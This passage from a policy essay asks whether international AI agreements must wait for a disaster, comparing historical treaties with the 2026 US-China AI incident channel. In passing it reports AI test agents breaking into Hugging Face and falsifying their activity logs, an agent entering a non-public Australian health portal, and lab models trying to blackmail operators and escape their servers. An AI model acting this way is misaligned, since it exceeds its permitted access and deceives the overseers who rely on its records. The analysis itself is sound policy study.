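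Such accounts tend to omit the Bhopal disaster. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The gas killed thousands of people, far more than died in the months after Chernobyl. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In 1986 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell local communities about dangerous chemicals, and the chemical industry expanded a voluntary safety programme. But no international agreements like the Chernobyl conventions followed. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for workplace standards, adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in 1993, more than eight years after the leak, and few states have ratified it.

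The gas from Bhopal stayed in India, so no other government had to protect its own population. That supports the condition on transboundary harm, but it is not the only possible reason. India pursued Union Carbide for compensation and settled in 1989 for $470 million, which made the case look like a dispute between a state and a company. The company blamed sabotage. A treaty on prevention would also have placed duties on rich countries whose firms ran plants abroad, and those countries had not suffered the harm. Bhopal fails several conditions at once, so the case cannot show which of them mattered.

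A shock can also help end an agreement. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, cautions that crises may affect existing arrangements differently from new ones. He cites a treaty on the northern fur seal that the United States declined to extend in the 1980s. Many observers attributed this to a sharp fall in seal numbers, which had persuaded American animal rights campaigners that the treaty was inadequate.

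### Antarctica and outer space

Governments have also made safety agreements without a disaster. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, banned nuclear explosions there and let the parties inspect one another's stations. Seven of the twelve had claimed territory, and the treaty left those claims unresolved. Scientists from the same countries had just worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, so the governments already had an example of cooperation to preserve.

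No accident in space prompted the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit and territorial claims on the Moon, and the United Nations General Assembly had adopted many of its principles in 1963. Still, the Soviet satellite *Sputnik* had alarmed Americans in 1957, and the Cuban crisis had occurred less than five years before the treaty opened for signature.

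Neither treaty required the leading powers to dismantle much, because nobody had put nuclear weapons in Antarctica or in orbit. Soviet and American leaders could each give up an option on condition that the other did, before any military service or industry had an interest in keeping it. Small demands also helped states agree on the hotline and, after Chernobyl, on a duty to warn, but in Antarctica and space it did not take a shock to keep the demands small. Acting in advance does not guarantee speed, however. Levy and colleagues cite Antarctica as a case in which states took two decades or more to agree.

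### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is harder to classify. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Producers resisted regulation for about a decade. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set up cooperation on research but did not limit CFCs, and agreed to keep working towards a protocol that would.

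In May 1985, two months after the convention, British scientists published measurements of a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the publication, and it entered into force at the start of 1989.

Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole influenced the negotiators. The review that lists the five conditions treats it as a warning shot that created public and political urgency. Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, claims more narrowly that it raised public interest and support for further research. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that delegates had left the hole out of their bargaining because scientists had not established its cause. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied that it had still changed the mood of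 the talks and made precaution easier to defend.

The order of events supports Benedick on one point. The hole could not have started the negotiations, because governments had already planned them, and scientists did not release the measurements that tied it firmly to CFCs until after the signing. *Resilience to exogenous shocks in environmental management regimes in the Arctic* likewise discusses the hole's effect on an ozone regime that already existed. Litfin's argument is compatible with this, because delegates can leave the hole out of their formal calculations and still read about it in the newspapers every week.

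Business interests had also changed. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American producers had reason to prefer limits that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly backed international limits in 1986. European shipping lines had also had a commercial reason to accept international rules after the *Titanic*, when American senators threatened to apply their own rules to foreign ships. The ozone hole probably helped governments win domestic support for a stronger protocol, but the talks and much of the industrial support seem to have had other causes.

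The first protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but it let the parties tighten the limits as the science improved. They did so repeatedly, and have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Levy and colleagues expected weak agreements like this one to do well if they contained a procedure for revising their own rules. The history of SOLAS also supports this expectation, since its technical standards kept pace with later disasters only after governments made amendments easier in 1974.

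### What large comparisons have found

Studies that cover many events reduce the problem of selection, although few deal with treaties. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether natural hazards had led 85 countries to improve their disaster policies. Under a United Nations framework from 2005, governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. The study compared each country's scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 and related the change to the number of floods, storms and other hazards in the earlier period, and to the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected. It measured hazards against each country's long-term average, so that an ordinary monsoon would not count as a shock.

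Scores rose in 63 of the 85 countries, but not because of the hazards. The link between hazards and policy change was very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for national income, starting scores and the type of hazard. Chile and Japan are both rich and had both suffered far more deaths than usual, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements of any country and Japan almost none.

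These results have limits. Governments scored themselves, and officials who had just seen their defences fail may have done so more harshly, which would hide real improvement. The study covers only eight years, and its count of many hazards may miss the effect of one exceptional disaster. It also concerns national policy, where a government does not need the consent of rivals. Still, Nohrstedt and colleagues found no general sign of the reform that many writers on policy assume follows disasters, even where one government could act alone.

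Manulak found that governments concluded more than a third of the United Nations' global environmental treaties in two bursts of two years, which coincided with large conferences in Stockholm in 1972 and Rio de Janeiro in 1992. No disaster explains the second burst. Most of the problems discussed in Rio had been growing for at least a decade, and the main proposals had been prominent for five years or more. Governments chose 1992 chiefly because it was the twentieth anniversary of the Stockholm conference. Representatives of 178 countries came, and the process produced three environmental conventions.

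Manulak explains this as a coordination problem. Revising an international institution takes a lot of diplomatic and political work, and a government will do it only if it expects others to do so at the same time. An anniversary or a summit gives governments a common date, which he calls a temporal focal point. A shock can serve the same purpose. On this account, Chernobyl mattered partly because it made foreign ministries work on nuclear accidents during the same summer.

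The 1972 naval agreement fits this explanation, since President Nixon's visit to Moscow gave the negotiators their deadline. But a deadline can do little when governments disagree about who should bear the costs, as happened in the pandemic talks, where negotiators missed theirs.

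## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US-China channel

During 2026 several incidents involving American AI models alarmed governments, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other about dangerous events. This appears to be another case of a shock followed by an agreement, though the two countries had already discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023. Two months after the September announcement, neither had published any rules for using the channel.

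### Talks before the incidents

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing. They approved further talks, which began in Switzerland in 2024.

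A large American delegation went to Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended said the Chinese officials dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese government sees these limits as an attempt to hold the country back.

American officials explain this differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the risk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials. Their companies concentrated on applying AI in industry, while American companies raced to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. He also says that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China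 was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks, and thinks it fell behind unintentionally.

These explanations lead to different expectations about a shock. Officials who found the danger abstract might change their minds after seeing evidence of it, while those who suspected a trap might see the same evidence as giving Washington another reason to freeze its lead.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. No AI disaster had prompted this, and as far as the public knows, neither government had planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so the promise required little of either. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". He told the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but its officials preferred to leave AI alone and did not seem interested.

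### Three shocks

The first shock of 2026 was a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the American company Anthropic restricted access in the spring. People in government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon and believed it could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. They were alarmed by what it could do rather than by any damage it had done.

The second was a break-in in July, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been testing the agents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited Reuters in reporting that there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs of their activity.

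In the third incident, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to OpenAI's account, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), one model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

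The last two cases were accidents, and both came from tests by a single company. They were easier to attribute than most cyberattacks because the developer could examine its own systems and say what had happened. The damage was small. Compared with the *Titanic* or Chernobyl, these were near-misses, but the Australian case showed that a test inside an American company could reach another state's computers.

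A rival government could mistake an accident like this for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as writing that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

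### From May to the September statements

The Trump administration changed its position in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Before President Trump's state visit to China that month, officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had led the two governments to quietly discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting "to open up a conversation", and that the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

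The change surprised people who followed American policy. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said US policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. A month earlier, a White House office had accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, though it did not say that Beijing approved.

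Officials worked out the channel in trade talks. China's commerce ministry says the two sides had their first AI dialogue at the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, held in the United States in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). They agreed to create a channel for major AI emergencies and to meet again before the end of the year.

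Xi then made a state visit to Washington. A few hours after the talks finished, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that evening, Friday 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account followed on Saturday.

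The American wording below comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese wording is the foreign ministry's, as The Straits Times reported it. The wording in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, differs only slightly from the ministry's.

| Point | United States | China |
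|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept the ordinary term. If "super intelligence" meant only the most powerful systems, the American text would cover fewer incidents than the Chinese one. Trump told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, which suggests that he was not trying to narrow the subject (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The difference is probably harmless unless one government later uses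 it to justify not reporting an accident with a less advanced system.

The summit also dealt with military accidents, and China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. On the same day, Trump ruled out anything that would slow American companies, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed the US led China by at least a year and did not want to share technology. Accepting a warning channel was consistent with this position because such a channel does not require either side to limit what it builds.

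### The understanding in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They were also setting up a direct way to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their own models. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention pre-release testing or human authority over decisions, so these may have been American hopes for the agenda rather than agreed subjects.

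The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. The two governments announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but gave few details.

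The most specific result came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the rule. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

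No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it named no limits on military systems. In its Czech report on the meeting, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained this or said how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also notes.

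If Bessent described the understanding accurately, it goes further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also harder to interpret. It is clear whether a weapon is nuclear, but armies already use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and assess threats, and a person who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds may have little influence on the result. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must stay with humans. He said specialists still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war and should work them out now.

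### What the channel still lacks

According to the Taiwanese report, the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue and were preparing for it through their trade consultations, both in person and online. Three days before the meeting was due, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still referred to the round as planned. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met.

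The channel had no announced start date when Bessent spoke, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) adds that he did not say whether it was already working. By mid-November, the governments had published no text for it beyond the sentences in their September statements. They had not said which incidents would count, who would send and receive the alerts, or what a government should do after receiving one. The short 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, specified even the cable route and the equipment.

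Specialists have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

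If the Australian incident had affected a Chinese government portal instead, Triolo's test would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have, because OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. A low threshold would give each side practice using the line and would catch accidents early. It would also require them to admit more embarrassing failures, and might produce so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention.

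Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to announce an attack it ordered, so a duty to notify can work only for accidents and for attacks by criminals or other outsiders. The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Sisson said that communication about an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

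A warning line also depends on what governments know. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, but private companies build most frontier models in the United States, so the government relies on them to report incidents. Triolo also thought the line would need technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutes or at new regulators.

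Secrecy is another difficulty. To show that an intrusion was accidental, a government might have to reveal what the model was doing and how it got in, which could help the other side's hackers or AI companies. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that gave away little, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

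Linking the AI dialogue to trade talks may both help and harm it. Bessent and He already negotiate regularly and can speak for their governments. But they also negotiate over tariffs, chips and critical minerals, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027. Chinese officials could postpone the AI dialogue during a trade dispute, as they suspended the maritime meetings in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan. American and Soviet naval officers protected their annual reviews partly by keeping them separate from the rest of the relationship.

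### New York, Paris and Bridgetown

Other governments wanted wider rules. On 23 September France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told the council that countries had to set safeguards. Amodei asked for an agreement to stop AI from building biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

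The two leading AI powers were less willing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it through new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that formed technology blocs and forced others to take sides. He wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. China's position leaves more room for a UN process, but it does not include limits on dangerous models, and openly released models are harder to withdraw after an accident.

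French President Emmanuel Macron pursued a smaller group. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to agree to its principles before gaining access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. Market access could give the Paris signatories influence over companies whose own governments refused to join, as it gave American senators leverage over European liners in 1912. But that would require legislation in countries whose customers those companies need, and the Paris Call is so far a statement of principles.

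Macron gave these figures in a video message to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which the United Nations and Barbados co-hosted late in 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed the summit by asking governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He cited recent technological outages, cyberattacks, and AI systems that behaved in ways their developers had not always expected. The Brussels Times reports that he wanted the framework by 2027, with independent and credible oversight.

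The Bridgetown appeal comes early in the treaty process, before any negotiating mandate or draft. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. Guterres said the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, so a framework without those two countries would leave out most of the danger he described. A low threshold for entry into force, like that of the Chernobyl conventions, would do little to solve this.

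### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation at home. On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet on the summit with Xi, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The promises are voluntary and unenforceable in court.

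Unlike the US-China channel, the accord covers how companies prevent accidents as well as what happens afterwards. But a company can leave it without breaking any law, and it does not bind Chinese developers. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times lists executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among those who have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

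Trump combined this approach with strong opposition to international rules. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to be careful". The Reuters article *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News the same week that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. He may see no contradiction, since an arrangement between two leaders gives no authority to the United Nations or to smaller countries. Trump has not named any rule he would accept.

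Some of his opponents in Congress wanted much more. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about how difficult it is to keep control of superintelligence, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that Congress could complicate policy towards China through hearings and investigations, but that White House decisions would remain influential.

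### How much the incidents caused

The strongest evidence for a link concerns Mythos. Officials named it as the reason for reviving the talks, and Sullivan, whose advice the same administration had ignored, said in May that its attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". The government already knew of the risk, since Sullivan had recommended the dialogue during the handover. Mythos seems to have made officials take it seriously by demonstrating an ability, without causing a disaster.

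The break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain the revival at the May summit, because it happened two months later. The Australian intrusion also came after the summit, in June. Both incidents gave officials and specialists a concrete idea of what an alert might report. They could also have sped up the September agreement, but the evidence for that is thin. Trump and Xi had arranged a series of meetings for the year, and each meeting gave their officials a deadline. Bessent might have brought the same channel to the September summit even if no agent had escaped from a test.

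Politics is also part of the explanation. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions on AI. China had its own reason to agree. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in Beijing as well as in Washington, and Remler said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". A government that believes it is behind has reason to want early warning of the leading country's accidents. Xi had already appeared to want a channel in 2023, so the events of 2026 may have done more to remove an obstacle in Washington than to change views in Beijing.

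The earlier talks make it hard to claim that a shock was necessary. Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons without one, and an American administration that wanted to continue the talks could have proposed an incident line in 2025. It is less clear that China would have accepted, given how the Geneva meeting went.

Several specialists doubt that much more will follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Remler wanted Washington to keep its expectations realistic. The Los Angeles Times described earlier agreements,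 on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity, that Washington came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage.

Others set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposed a harder subject for the next stage, which was what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had also listed testing before release, but he spoke only of exchanging methods. A common requirement would affect how quickly companies could sell new models, something both governments have so far avoided.

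## Will AI agreements wait for a disaster?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, although no AI disaster had happened. They did not agree to limit what their companies build. People who want such limits disagree about whether governments will accept them without a far worse shock than the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The argument that a crisis must come first

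Wilkinson and colleagues describe international AI governance as deadlocked. They point to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing and the gap between public and private money. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. Regulators therefore depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. Governments and voters also increasingly disagree about basic facts, and a rule is hard to enforce when states dispute whether anyone has broken it. They think better summits would not remove these obstacles, so rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis.

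Their paper appeared in March 2026, two months before the Trump administration reopened talks with China. The September agreement is consistent with it, since the paper allows for limited coordination in narrow areas, but the two governments moved sooner than the paper's readers would have expected.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. He accepts that governments can sometimes act quickly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, but thinks climate change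 is a more worrying comparison, because governments still struggle to act on it even though scientists largely agree about the problem. AI is moving faster, and scientists have no such agreement about it.

Most of Chesterman's examples are world wars, which killed tens of millions of people and destroyed the governments that might have objected to a new order. The IAEA began work only in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments agreed on the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without a disaster, but these do not contradict his claim, which is about major institutions. The claim applies best to an AI agreement that needs a powerful international inspectorate, and much less to a promise to share warnings.

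The recent history of AI summits better supports Chesterman's side. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 to discuss AI safety, and several then founded safety institutes. Chesterman notes that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its name and struck many attendees as a trade show. No shock had kept the subject on leaders' minds. In mid-2026, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, he saw signs of change. Concern about cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to arrange government checks on frontier models before release, though the checks were voluntary and the government classified its testing process.

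### What a warning shot would have to show

In debates about AI, the term "warning shot" covers accidents, attacks and alarming test results. The disasters behind earlier agreements, such as Chernobyl and the sinking of the *Titanic*, alerted governments to the risk of similar disasters. But an AI warning shot would have to convince leaders of a danger from more capable systems than the one that caused it, and perhaps of a different kind of danger.

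Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI development, doubt that a disaster would prompt an agreement. Their online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to build better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its rules, they could say that a cleverer model would have noticed the trick.

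Readers can accept part of this argument without accepting its claims about superintelligence. Governments usually regulate the thing that went wrong. After Chernobyl, for example, they adopted conventions that covered reactors but not nuclear weapons. A disaster caused by criminals using AI would probably lead to rules about criminals' access to AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think people have already ignored several warnings. In laboratory tests, models have tried to blackmail their operators and to escape from the servers they ran on. Most people dismissed these results because the tests were contrived and the models misbehaved only some of the time. When a later model does the same thing a little more competently, it is no longer news. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious.

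Gradual change can also dull alarm about real harm. Armed drones have hunted soldiers in Ukraine since at least 2024, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, to little reaction abroad. Chesterman adds that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its cause. But the reaction to Mythos shows that people do not always get used to steady progress. American officials had seen one new model after another, yet Mythos still led them to change their policy within weeks, perhaps because they could picture what it might do to a bank.

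A warning can also come too late, or be so severe that governments can't act on it. In a serious AI-assisted pandemic, governments would be busy with hospitals, vaccines and the economy, while AI development might continue almost as before. By the time ministers could consider a treaty, companies might have built the systems it was meant to prevent.

A shock might also speed up the race. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August, but the satellite frightened them far more. Within a year Congress had passed a law to pay for more scientists and engineers, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had tripled. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature only after more than nine years.

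An event's effect on cooperation may depend less on how frightening it is than on whether it shows a rival's strength, as *Sputnik* did, or a loss of control, as Chernobyl did. An AI model that gave one country a sudden military advantage would probably push others to catch up, while an AI that escaped from its developers would give every government some reason to be careful. Mythos had elements of both. It brought the two governments back to talks, but it also gave the Chinese technologists who despaired at it good reason to work harder.

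In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario that a *Sputnik*-style reaction could lead to, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then to control its development worldwide. They think this would make it harder for terrorists to obtain dangerous models, but they rate the risks of war, of losing control of AI and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, so these ratings come from committed opponents of a race.

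### Agreements that come before a disaster

Governments can make smaller agreements while they wait, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they promised to keep AI out of nuclear command. Chesterman thinks such a ban is gaining wider support. He also points out that human rights supporters deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many countries could accept. This approach can work, but it is slow. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it did not take effect until 1976.

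A scheduled summit can create some of the pressure to reach an agreement that a disaster would. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, suggested that they might build trust by starting with farm trade, which he considered fairly easy, but he counted AI and chips among the hard subjects.

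In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts of disasters to trigger regulation, so that nobody would have to wait for a dangerous ability to appear in a test or after release. An outside body would build AI forecasting models, called evaluators, and give them read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on with its plans.

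Abaluck's proposal would answer the objection that a warning may come too late, at least within one country. Between rival countries, it has the same problem as verification, because the evaluators would need to see almost everything. Companies could also dispute a forecast more easily than a death toll. Abaluck would build the evaluators on frontier models, so a government would have to trust the kind of system it was worried about.

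Governments reached the small AI agreements of 2024 and 2026 without waiting for a disaster. Those agreements required little of them, so they do not show that governments would accept more demanding commitments before one. The agreements may still matter in a crisis, because officials who already know their counterparts can draft a new agreement faster.

### Scoring AI on the historical conditions

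The historical cases suggest that several conditions help a shock lead to an agreement, though no single one was necessary. The scores below are rough judgements, and some changed much more than others in 2026.

| Condition | Start of 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Weak | Good for accidents with a company's own systems, weak for most attacks and outbreaks |
| Harm across borders | Seen mainly in espionage | Shown in accidents too, with little damage |
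| Equal exposure of the main powers | Weak | Still weak |
| Standing body | None with authority | A UN scientific panel and a US-China dialogue |
| Ready solutions | Models for warnings, few for limits | Much the same |

Attribution improved most, because OpenAI could trace the July break-in and the Australian intrusion to its own tests. Deliberate attacks are harder to attribute. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* splits responsibility for such an attack among the state that ordered it, the operators who got round the model's safeguards and the company that ran the model. It adds that bodies such as NATO and the Security Council have no agreed way of dividing the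 blame.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord does not require companies to report incidents to a regulator and sets no deadline for reporting them.

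Finding the source of an accident is easier than explaining why it happened. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which retrain a model until unexpected behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Not knowing the cause would make it hard to write a safety standard for building models.

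The Australian case demonstrated that AI can cause harm across borders, which had previously been only plausible. It gave Australia a grievance, but not the kind Sweden had in April 1986, when fallout from Chernobyl fell on its citizens.

The score for equal exposure has hardly changed. All three shocks that alarmed governments in 2026 involved American models. A government that believes it leads has less reason to accept limits, and one that is behind has less reason to stop before it catches up. In the worst breakdown that Wilkinson and colleagues imagine, several large AI providers fail at once, and banks, hospitals and food distribution fail as a result. China relies largely on its own models, so it might escape much of the damage if the providers were American. But criminals who obtained a model like Mythos could threaten banks in both countries. Chernobyl and SARS show that a low score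 for equal exposure does not rule out a treaty.

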